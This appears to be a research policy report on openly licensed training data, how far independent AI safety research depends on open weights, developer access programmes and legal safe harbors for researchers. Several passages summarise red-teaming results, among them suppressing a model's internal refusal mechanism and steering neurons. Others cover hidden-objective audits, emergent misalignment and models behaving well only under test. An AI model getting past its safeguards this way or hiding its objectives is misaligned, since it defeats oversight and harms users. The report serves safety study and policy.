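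The researchers first compared datasets by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed datasets on every test, and beat the one trained on the original Pile on all but two. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model did better on scientific and school knowledge. The Common Pile model did clearly worse on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because openly licensed text includes few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sport.

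The finished models also did well against older models of the same size. Comma trained on 1 trillion tokens beat Llama 1 7B and other models with similar training on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at programming. The version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2 7B. But both Llama models came out in 2023, and Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from the same period as Comma, outperformed it on most tests after training on 36 trillion tokens.

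The difference in data is considerable:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma | 1.8 billion | 0.17 trillion | Common Pile |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 7 billion | 1 trillion | Common Pile |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 7 billion | 2 trillion | Common Pile, with more repetition |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Mostly public web text, without sites that opted out |
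| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | Largely undisclosed |

To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to train on some sources up to 16 times. Repetition yields diminishing returns and increases memorization, though the memorized text is openly licensed. Newer collections help only a little. *The German Commons* contains 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) contains 211 billion tokens, and models trained on it beat those trained on other permissive datasets by a margin that grew with model size. Even with no overlap, these two collections would total about 1% of Qwen3's training data.

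*MixtureVitae* also shows how developers can get better results by relaxing the definition of permitted data. It combines licensed and public-domain text with what it calls "risk-mitigated" text, which has no express licence. Apertus, the Swiss model, relaxes the definition further. Its developers respected websites' requests not to be used for AI training, but most people who wrote the remaining pages never gave permission. Apertus therefore isn't strictly a permitted-data model, and a broad version of the Munich rule would still threaten it. The training method that keeps it from learning passages word for word gives it better protection.

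TinyComma is the newest and smallest Comma model. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that it is the best permissively trained model of its size but performs worse than the larger Comma models and models trained on legally riskier text.

Open licences don't remove every legal problem. People sometimes repost copyrighted works under a false open licence, and an openly licensed government report may quote a copyrighted novel. Many open licences also require credit to the author, which a model can't reliably give when it reproduces a passage. Developers disagree about how strict they need to be. Kandpal and colleagues accept licences that make users share adapted works on the same terms, whereas *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* excludes them. Still, a developer that has checked its sources carefully faces far less risk than one that trained on Books3.

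Better data could narrow the gap in ability. The Common Pile already includes almost 300,000 public-domain books scanned by the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive. Many were converted to text with old recognition software, and EleutherAI expects modern software to improve them substantially. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) describes another large collection of books, which Harvard's law library released in the same month as the Common Pile. But old books can't replace recent text about software or current events, so a developer that needs a lot of additional modern material will probably have to buy some of it.

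For safety research, permitted-data models are useful but too weak to replace the leading open models. Comma is well suited to work on how models learn and memorize, because researchers can inspect all its training data as well as its weights. Its tests covered general knowledge, simple reasoning and short programming problems, but not long tasks in which a model might cheat, hide its intentions or notice that someone is testing it. A model has to plan and follow instructions fairly well before it can do these things in a way worth studying. Comma also lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into a capable assistant, and EleutherAI was still looking for openly licensed data for that stage. Muse Spark Open, which Meta built for long programming tasks, has more than 100 times as many parameters as Comma.

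## How far does independent safety research depend on open weights?

Interpretability research outside the AI companies depends heavily on open weights, because hosted services reveal very little of a model's internal computation. Red-teaming depends on them less, because a tester can attack a hosted model through its chat window. Sometimes the tester has to, since most people use the hosted service. There appears to be no published count of the share of safety research that uses open weights. The available counts cover AI research in general, so any estimate has to rest largely on what each research method technically requires.

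### Which models do researchers use?

The most detailed count covers research on language technology. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used an AI model to read 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and to list every model that each paper's authors had run. When they checked 100 papers by hand, the lists were about 95% accurate. Among papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model and 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. At the field's three main conferences, open-weight models overtook closed ones in 2024:

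| Year | Papers | Used an open-weight model | Used a major closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,430 | 23% | 33% |
| 2024 | 3,139 | 67% | 62% |
| 2025 | 4,955 | 82% | 65% |
| 2026, to June | 2,650 | 88% | 65% |

The columns overlap because many papers compare several models.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles from all fields and found 157,446 that used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, used an open-weight family, and 87.2% of the papers that used several families included at least one open-weight family. For all papers together, that comes to about 72%. Much of the recent growth came from Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22.0% of the papers that used one family in 2026, while Meta's Llama fell from 12.0%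 to 8.6% in a year.

Older counts are less useful. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, found 6,198 preprints up to June 2024 that named a specific model in the title or abstract. Of these, 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 only open ones and 933 both, but a preprint can name a model without using it. *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model* (2025) measured use across the sciences and found that open-weight models dominated, though its figures include vision models, which scientists used even more than language models.

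None of these counts shows how many papers needed the weights. A researcher who only sends prompts to Llama is using an open-weight model, but could have done the same with a closed one. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 frequently cited papers that mentioned one of eight open model families, and identified 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. About 67% of the 258 fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. In a comparison group of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts. Miller and colleagues chose the 258 papers because they needed weights, so the percentages describe what researchers do with weights, not how often research requires them.

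*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the capability of the largest open-weight model in each. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and recorded their datasets, their definitions of harm and how they judged success. Neither review compared open with closed models. The Hugging Face download totals can't fill this gap because they don't separate researchers from other users.

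### What the weights make possible

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) claims that some interpretability and alignment research requires direct access to a model's parameters. Four common methods show which research requires it.

The first, training a sparse autoencoder, is a way of finding out what concepts a model represents. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons (its individual computing units), so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that untangles them. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at some layer. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations *x* from a long list of features *f*, most of which should be zero. In a standard version, training minimizes

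‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

where *x̂* is the rebuilt version, the features *fᵢ* are never negative, and λ sets the penalty for using many of them at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how a related tool might find one feature for Michael Jordan and another for sport, which combine into a feature for discussions of basketball. With text-only access, there are no activations to record and the work cannot begin.

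Results from sparse autoencoders need careful checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, lists several known problems. Some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

Finding a concept in the activations also doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, researchers replace activations. They might save the activations from one layer while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in", then insert them at the same point while it runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations helped to determine the city.

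Steering also changes activations, but its purpose is to control the model's behaviour. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting just three neurons in a middle layer to a high value makes the model continue with a word of opposite meaning, such as "lie", instead of "truth". The change takes a few lines of code. A user of a hosted service can ask the model to say the opposite, but this doesn't reveal which neurons are responsible.

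Researchers can test whether safety training lasts by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, perhaps harmless data, and then checking whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Commercial fine-tuning services allow the same test on some closed models, but Miller and colleagues object that these services disclose little or nothing about how the training works, which weakens any scientific conclusion. They found only eight papers that had used such a service, all with models from the GPT-3 family.

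Researchers have made important safety findings through fine-tuning services, which let them train a model without access to its weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code, and found that it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers needed open models to find out what had changed inside a model that behaved this way.

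### Two studies without the weights

Two recent studies by outside researchers, one on interpretability and one on red-teaming, show how much text-only access would have taken away.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment on whether a model answers with a fact learned in training or copies a false statement from the prompt. A typical prompt states that Google developed the iPhone and ends with "iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete with "Apple" from training or "Google" from the prompt. The original researchers had traced the outcome to particular attention heads, the components that move information between words. The new study confirmed their main findings on the same two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, but found that the heads were much less specialized in Llama 3.1 8B.

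With text-only access, the researchers could have counted how often each model answered "Apple" or "Google" and tested how rewording the prompt changed the answer. They could not have measured what any attention head contributed, switched heads off to test whether they mattered, or compared the heads in the older models with those in Llama. They also benefited from having the original files, because anyone can still run the same GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019.

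The red-teaming study would have lost less without open weights. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers, then tested whether different ways of judging an attack lead to different conclusions. They gave 520 harmful requests to two Llama models under two kinds of attack, producing 2,080 responses. One attack added text to the prompt, and the other suppressed the model's internal tendency to refuse. Eight automated evaluators judged the responses, and a person labelled the 1,040 responses to the text attack.

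On those 1,040 responses, the person judged that the attack had succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a negligible difference. But the rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to one evaluator, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to another. A researcher could therefore have concluded that either model was safer, depending on the evaluator.

Text-only access would have ruled out the internal attack and half of the responses. Wan and colleagues also could not have tailored the text attack to these models, since doing so uses gradients, though they might have reused text that someone else had found with an open model. They could probably still have reached the main finding, because it depends on several evaluators judging the same responses, and those responses could have come from any model. Five of the eight evaluators were themselves closed models.

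### What a copy adds to red-teaming

Researchers with a copy of a model's weights can repeat their tests on it, whereas companies change their hosted models and eventually withdraw them. Dong and colleagues found that, of the papers that used a major closed model, 71.6% used at least one version whose retirement the developer had since announced, and 34.3% used at least one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every major closed model used was gone, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

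Even while a service is running, it can be hard to know which model it provides. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) cites evidence that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within three months. Researchers make the problem worse by describing their models vaguely. Of the references to closed models that Dong and colleagues found, only 14% gave an exact version. Companies that resell access may also supply a different model from the one they advertise.

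A copy also gives the tester more independence from the developer. Red-teaming a hosted model means sending requests that its developer tries to prevent, and the developer may suspend the tester's account. It can also log the prompts and see an unpublished attack or a critical study in progress. If it later trains a model on test questions from those logs, the test loses its value. With the weights on their own computers, researchers can test privately and decide when to tell the developer. They lose some of this privacy if they rent computers from a cloud company.

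Filters also complicate testing. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict some requests about chemical and biological risks, often by running a smaller model that checks what users ask. A tester who gets no answer may not know whether the main model would have refused or the filter blocked the request. With the weights, the tester can examine the main model without the filter.

These advantages apply only to models whose weights are available. Attacking Llama on a private computer reveals little about whether ChatGPT's filters work, and a flaw in those filters could affect far more people. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends using an open-weight model whenever possible, except in research where the closed model is itself the object of study. Much red-teaming falls under that exception.

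### Do outside audits need more than text?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside auditors need access to more than a model's text output. They noted that queries miss many failures, that auditors can't tell from a bad answer what caused it, and that a model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong. They relied mostly on earlier technical research, not on a direct comparison of auditors with different levels of access.

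Anthropic came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the weights made the difference, because the successful teams also used the training data. Four teams and one model are also a very small sample.

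In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, suppressing the refusal mechanism worked better than adding text to the prompt, by 58 to 91 percentage points across all eight evaluators. An auditor who tried only the text attack would have greatly underestimated how often these models could produce harmful answers. The higher success rate reflects a real danger for an open-weight model, since anyone can make the same internal change. It is less relevant to a closed model whose users can only send text, unless somebody steals the weights.

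Barez and colleagues agree that testing behaviour alone is inadequate, particularly for a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. But they say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods can catch such failures. If they cannot, losing access to weights would do less immediate damage to safety, though it would still make it harder for outsiders to improve the methods.

### Do findings on open models carry over?

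The major interpretability results on closed models have come from the models' developers. Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and traced some of the internal steps behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers in 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this work without its help. The results are also hard for outsiders to check, because they can try the method on an open model but can't repeat the experiments on Claude.

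Outside research still contributed to these advances. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues helped develop sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023 using small open models from the Pythia family. Anthropic developed the same approach at about the same time and later applied it to Claude. Methods developed on open models can therefore be useful for closed ones even when the findings are not.

The strongest open models are fairly close to the strongest closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts it at 6 to 12 months, citing estimates from 2024 and 2025.

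Interpretability researchers have often worked much further behind than that. In the review by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Better open models were available for much of that period. The review is from 2024, and habits may have changed since. Hardware was one of the obstacles it identified. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. By the same calculation, Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion, needs about 1.6 terabytes, or at least 21 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, though compressed versions need less. In the papers that Dong and colleagues examined, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters.

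How well small models work as substitutes depends partly on whether similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms, an idea Sawant and Krejčí call the universality hypothesis. If it were false, researchers would have to start again with every model. The iPhone experiment gives it mixed support. The main findings held for both GPT-2 and Pythia, but the specialized heads were much less distinct in Llama. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also cautions that GPT-2 Small may work in a qualitatively different way from larger models.

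Red-teamers are more concerned with behaviour that weak models can't produce, such as cheating on a long programming task. Research on old or small models can still explain how refusal works, but is a poor guide to how a much more capable agent would behave if left alone for a day.

### Evidence from mice and books

Nobody can yet observe what happens to AI safety research when open releases stop. Economists have studied changes in access in other sciences, but in those cases researchers gained access rather than lost it.

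In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray and colleagues studied how easier access to genetically engineered mice affected later research. DuPont controlled patents on two important techniques for producing such mice and imposed strict terms on academic users. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made mice produced with these techniques much easier for academics to use. Murray and colleagues compared citations to the papers introducing these mice with citations to papers on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Research building on the newly accessible mice increased significantly. New researchers entered the field and explored a wider range of topics, and easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice.

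Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser studied copyright directly in *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2021). During the Second World War, the US government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books, which made the books much cheaper. Biasi and Moser compared later citations to these books with citations to Swiss science books, which the programme did not cover. The German books gained citations in new research, and scientists at less affluent institutions accounted for much of the increase.

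Both studies suggest that easier access changes who does research as well as how much they do. This is relevant to safety research, where an unusual test by a small group may find a problem that the developer missed. But the comparison has several weaknesses:

- Citations measure how much follow-on research there was, not whether it made anything safer.
- Losing access may not simply reverse the effects of gaining it. Researchers who have already downloaded a model can keep using it, and those who lose access to new models can still query closed ones.
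- The wartime programme took rights from enemy owners after the books had been written. It therefore says little about whether authors would write less if they expected to lose control of their work.
- A chemistry handbook or a laboratory mouse is much harder to misuse on a large scale than a capable AI model.

The studies therefore support the prediction that closing models would narrow independent research, especially at poorer institutions, but they can't show by how much.

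### What would happen if releases stopped?

The immediate effect would be small. Researchers would still have the models they had downloaded, and Trišović points out that they can run archived weights indefinitely. Basic interpretability research might continue for years with little disruption, since GPT-2 is still in use seven years after its release.

Scientists do lose interest in models, however, and they are doing so faster. Trišović followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them, using an AI model to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, while use of models released in 2023 peaked after about 18 months. The time a model's use stayed above half of its peak was 23% shorter for each later year of release, so a model released three years after another would stay in wide use for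 less than half as long. Whether the weights were open made little difference.

These figures probably overstate how quickly researchers would abandon the last open models. Scientists usually stop using a model because a better one has appeared, so many would keep using the last open models if no better ones were released. The more serious problem is that these models would fall further behind the systems companies were deploying. If open models trail by 6 to 12 months today, then two years after the last release they would trail by two and a half to three years. A researcher limited to models as old as Llama 3.1, which is now almost two and a half years old, could still study refusal or memorization, but would have trouble studying the long tasks that current models perform on their own.

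Chinese developers would probably keep releasing models, but Western researchers would still lose a good deal. In Dunivin's adjusted figures for single-family papers in 2026, authors with no visible link to China used Chinese open-weight models in 9.2% of papers and other open-weight models in 18.5%. Models from outside China therefore made up about two-thirds of their open-weight use.

University groups that can run a model but cannot afford to train one would probably lose the most. Almost 90% of the weight-dependent papers that Miller and colleagues examined had authors at academic institutions, partly because academics publish more than companies do. Researchers at a leading AI company would lose the least, since they could still study their employer's models. Outside red-teamers who only send prompts would also lose relatively little, unless they needed an unchanging model or one without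 filters.

The effect on poorer countries is less obvious. Bengio and colleagues argue that open weights are critical for communities that cannot afford to develop their own models. But Dong and colleagues found that researchers in richer countries used open-weight models more. In each year from 2023 to 2025, countries whose share of open-weight papers was 10 percentage points higher tended to have a GDP per person 20–33% higher. Among the 20 countries and regions that published the most, Brazil had the lowest share, at 23%. This is only a correlation, but hardware is a plausible reason for it. A researcher with a laptop can pay for a few thousand queries to a closed model but cannot run a large open one. Open weights are therefore most useful to groups with moderate computing power, and many of the poorest researchers already depend on hosted services.

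## Can access granted by developers replace released weights?

Access granted by developers can only partly replace released weights. Developers offer many outside researchers free use of their models, and they let a few evaluators test models before release. But hardly any of this access includes a model's internal activations, which most interpretability research needs, and the developer decides who gets access and for how long. Researchers can already run experiments on activations over the internet, but so far only on models whose weights are public.

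### The forms of access

| Form | Who qualifies | What they can reach | Scale | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free accounts and credits | Academics and non-profit researchers who apply | Text, from public models | Up to 100,000 people in one programme | Mostly the researcher, under the developer's usage policy |
| Fine-tuning services | Paying customers | Fine-tuning, on models the developer selects | Anyone who can pay | Mostly the researcher, under the developer's terms |
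| Early access for governments | State testing institutes | Text, sometimes with safeguards switched off | A few institutes | The institute and the developer, by agreement |
| Outside evaluators | Organisations the developer picks | Usually text, occasionally unreleased models and their written reasoning | A few organisations | The evaluator, except for confidential information |
| Fellowships and placements | Applicants the developer selects | Anything from public models to a place on a research team | 10–15 people in Anthropic's first group | Varies |
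| Remote experiments | Researchers whom the model's provider authorises | Internal activations of open-weight models | Many users share one copy | The researcher |

The largest programmes give the least access. OpenAI is offering free ChatGPT accounts to 100,000 academics, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Most will probably use the model for work in their own subject rather than study it. API credits are more useful for safety research because they let researchers send prompts automatically. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits to non-profits and people with a post at a research organisation, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The credits last 12 months and work only on public models. Anthropic gives credits for safety and alignment research, but not for unreleased or experimental models.

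Fellowships provide more support, though not always more access. Anthropic started its programme in 2024 with places for 10 to 15 people to work with its researchers for six months. Anthropic's fellows typically publish their research, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), while Google places students on its research teams for several months. OpenAI gives its safety fellows a stipend, mentors and credits, but no access to its internal systems.

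Government institutes sometimes get more access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had let the British and American AI institutes test versions of its models that had no safeguards. This helps testers tell whether the model itself refused a request or a filter blocked it.

In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten academic access programmes in September, six of them run by AI companies. Six of the ten did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone had used it. Lavinda, a chemist, also described one award of 25 accounts. The university required staff to get approval even for free AI tools, and 18 days after the request it had sent only an automatic receipt. One request is weak evidence about universities in general, and the same rule might have delayed a downloaded model too. But the case shows that the number of accounts awarded can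 overstate the amount of research.

### How a remote experiment works

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, runs large open-weight models on shared GPUs. Researchers can read and change the models' activations without downloading the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built it, describe a process that would work as follows for the experiment with the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower:

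1. The researcher installs NDIF's free software, NNsight, and downloads an outline of the model, which lists its layers and connections but leaves out the weights. The model's provider controls who can download this outline.
2. The researcher writes a few lines of Python. They tell the model to save the activations at one layer while it processes the Colosseum sentence, insert them at the same layer while it processes the Eiffel Tower sentence, and report the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome". NNsight doesn't run these lines immediately. It converts them into a graph that records which values to read, what to calculate and where to write the results.
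3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF passes it to the GPUs that already hold the model. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B takes up many GPUs, and each one receives the whole graph.
4. The model processes the sentences. When it reaches the chosen layer, NDIF carries out the researcher's instructions and then lets the computation continue with the new values.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher asked to save, which in this case are two probabilities.

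The changes last only for that experiment, so many people can use one copy of the model without interfering with each other. In the developers' tests, models with 3 billion parameters or more were faster to use remotely than to load on a dedicated machine, because NDIF keeps its models loaded. NDIF also supports gradients and training.

National Deep Inference Fabric's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS model among its available models. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service built on the same design. Neither service solves the copyright problem, because the host must hold the weights lawfully. A remote service protects its users fairly well, because a researcher who receives two probabilities has no copy of anything. But an order against the host would cut off every user at once.

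NDIF would also run out of new models if developers stopped releasing weights, unless the developers offered a similar service themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could do this while keeping their weights secret. Anthropic's own staff had a tool for inspecting models remotely, called Garçon, as early as 2021. It gave each user a separate copy of the model, an expense that NDIF's design avoids. Whether companies offer such a service therefore depends mainly on whether they are willing.

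### What evaluators have been able to do

A few evaluators have received information that they could not have got from released weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, assessed the danger from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning, which companies often hide from users. METR also reviewed confidential evidence about how the companies control their agents, which even the most generous open-weight developers do not normally publish.

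METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential evidence METR could publish, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public report and, except where the report notes otherwise, withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This is a good arrangement by current standards, but it covered only one evaluator and one month.

Access to model internals is much rarer. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. They expect such work to take more than 20 business days per model because the methods are still experimental. They think a middle level of access is already "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

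Even text-only testing is often frustrating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists very low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates that invalidate earlier results. When their servers are busy, some providers switch to a weaker or compressed model without telling the evaluator. The evaluator could then publish a safety result for a model it had not tested.

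### Independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) says evaluators audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. METR says the companies it works with have given it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research.

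An evaluator that needs the same company's cooperation next year has a reason to soften this year's report. There is no clear evidence that any has done so, but outsiders would struggle to detect it, especially when evaluators are bound by confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that staff must not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. Those rules are reasonable for an organisation that companies trust with their secrets, but they make it hard for the public to learn what an evaluator asked for and didn't get.

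Access programmes give academics little long-term security. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviewed the programmes that African evaluation projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and researchers had to apply again for each new project. None of the commercial programmes had public rules on what researchers could publish. The developers' ordinary usage policies also applied, and red-teamers may well break them by trying to provoke forbidden behaviour. Some companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who do this in good faith.

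Selection also influences research before anyone writes a report, because applicants will tend to propose projects that the developer is likely to approve. Even fair selection could easily reduce the kind of variety that easier access brought to research on engineered mice.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons not to give everyone full access. A model without safeguards could help a criminal attack computer systems, and each new way into a company's servers gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. Activations and training details can also reveal to competitors how a company built its model.

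Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where evaluators can work on sensitive material without taking it away. A service like NDIF could also return less data, such as summary statistics instead of complete activations. These measures address theft and trade secrets better than misuse, since a vetted researcher still learns how to break the model. The case for secrecy is weaker for older models that competitors have overtaken, so developers could start by opening those models' internals.

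Copyright gives developers another reason to be cautious about granting access to output probabilities, because researchers could use them to measure memorization and copyright plaintiffs could use the results. A developer that withheld its weights for fear of copyright claims would have the same reason to refuse this kind of access, however secure the arrangements were.

### Could the law require access?

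The European Union has the clearest legal power to require access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate serious risks, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts could include academics, but they would be answering the Commission's questions. The standard in the EU's voluntary code of practice is less definite, since AI developers are only expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

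The United States has relied on voluntary promises. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. In a September letter that ARI (2026) published, a coalition of advocacy groups told senators that such commitments cover only what companies allow. The coalition wants audits to be compulsory and independent.

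*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would go further. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would instead rely on independent verification organisations. In the July version of FRONTIER, a new Commerce Department official would license and supervise these organisations (Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced MONITOR, had earlier praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside the companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

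Massachusetts could act sooner. Its Senate has passed a requirement that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. But the House version of the bill lacks this requirement, and the whole bill will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by January 5 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

These proposals would make access less dependent on a company's goodwill, but they mainly serve regulators. An evaluator inside a company would check whether a model was safe enough under the law, and would have little time to investigate how models represent truth or why a safety method works. Making tests compulsory also doesn't guarantee that they are good. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies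 than the public.

### Which research could continue

Controlled access can support most research on how current services behave, including jailbreak tests and surveys of harmful answers. It is usually the only way for outsiders to test unreleased models or examine a company's internal precautions. Researchers can also use fine-tuning services for experiments like the one that trained GPT-4o on insecure code, as long as companies keep selling those services.

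Interpretability research would suffer much more. Under current arrangements, outsiders could study older models they had downloaded but could examine almost nothing inside new ones. If developers opened their models to NDIF-style experiments, much of this work could continue, including studies of models too large for a university to run. Researchers still couldn't repeat an experiment years later unless the developer also kept old models available. Access would be least secure for research that a developer expects to be embarrassing or legally dangerous, such as measuring memorization of books.

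Early, speculative work also fits badly into an application process. A student can download a small model and immediately try an idea that no selection committee would fund. Small models trained on permitted data could preserve some of that freedom, but only the developers of the most capable systems, and people they approved, could then test whether a new method worked on those systems.

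## What have earlier research safe harbors protected?

Earlier safe harbors have mostly protected testing. US regulators let researchers break digital locks to look for security flaws, federal prosecutors have a policy of not charging them for it, and some AI companies promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts. Several court rulings and statutes also protect copies that researchers make and keep. Very little protects those who supply what researchers study, which for AI means the developers that publish model weights and the websites that host them.

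The best-established protections cover people who send prompts to a hosted chatbot, for whom a ruling that weights are copies would change little. Such a ruling would threaten laboratories that keep downloaded models, and developers even more.

### Testing: digital locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. These works include software, so a researcher who defeats the encryption on a car's computer to look for flaws may break this law. Section 1201 has a permanent exemption for security testing, but only if the computer's owner or operator gives permission.

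Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters have to show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). The exemption for security research grew gradually:

| Review | What researchers gained or failed to gain |
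|---|---|
| 2006 | Testing of music CDs whose copy protection created security flaws |
| 2010 | Testing of video games on personal computers |
| 2015 | Testing of consumer devices, voting machines, cars and some medical devices, under strict conditions |
| 2018 | No more fixed list of devices, and no requirement to work in a controlled environment |
| 2021 | No more loss of the exemption for breaking some other law |
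| 2024 | Renewal, but no exemption for research on AI trustworthiness |

The 2021 change was important because researchers could previously lose their section 1201 protection over an unrelated violation. They can still be liable for the violation itself.

The exemption would not help a laboratory whose copy of a model infringes copyright, because the Librarian can exempt only noninfringing uses. Open weights also usually have no access controls to circumvent.

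### Testing: the 2024 refusal

Jonathan Weiss made the AI request, asking that researchers be allowed to bypass access controls on generative models to study bias. HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, and two policy groups asked the Copyright Office to also cover research on other harmful outputs, including copyright infringement and sexual imagery. Opponents included a group of copyright owners and the organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

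The researchers complained that AI companies can close their accounts, limit the number of prompts they send and block some prompts. Many companies' terms also prohibit attempts to get around safety measures. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register accepted that the research was valuable but concluded that these restrictions came from the companies' control of their own services and their contracts with users, not from section 1201. Even if the Librarian had granted the exemption, a company could still have closed a researcher's account.

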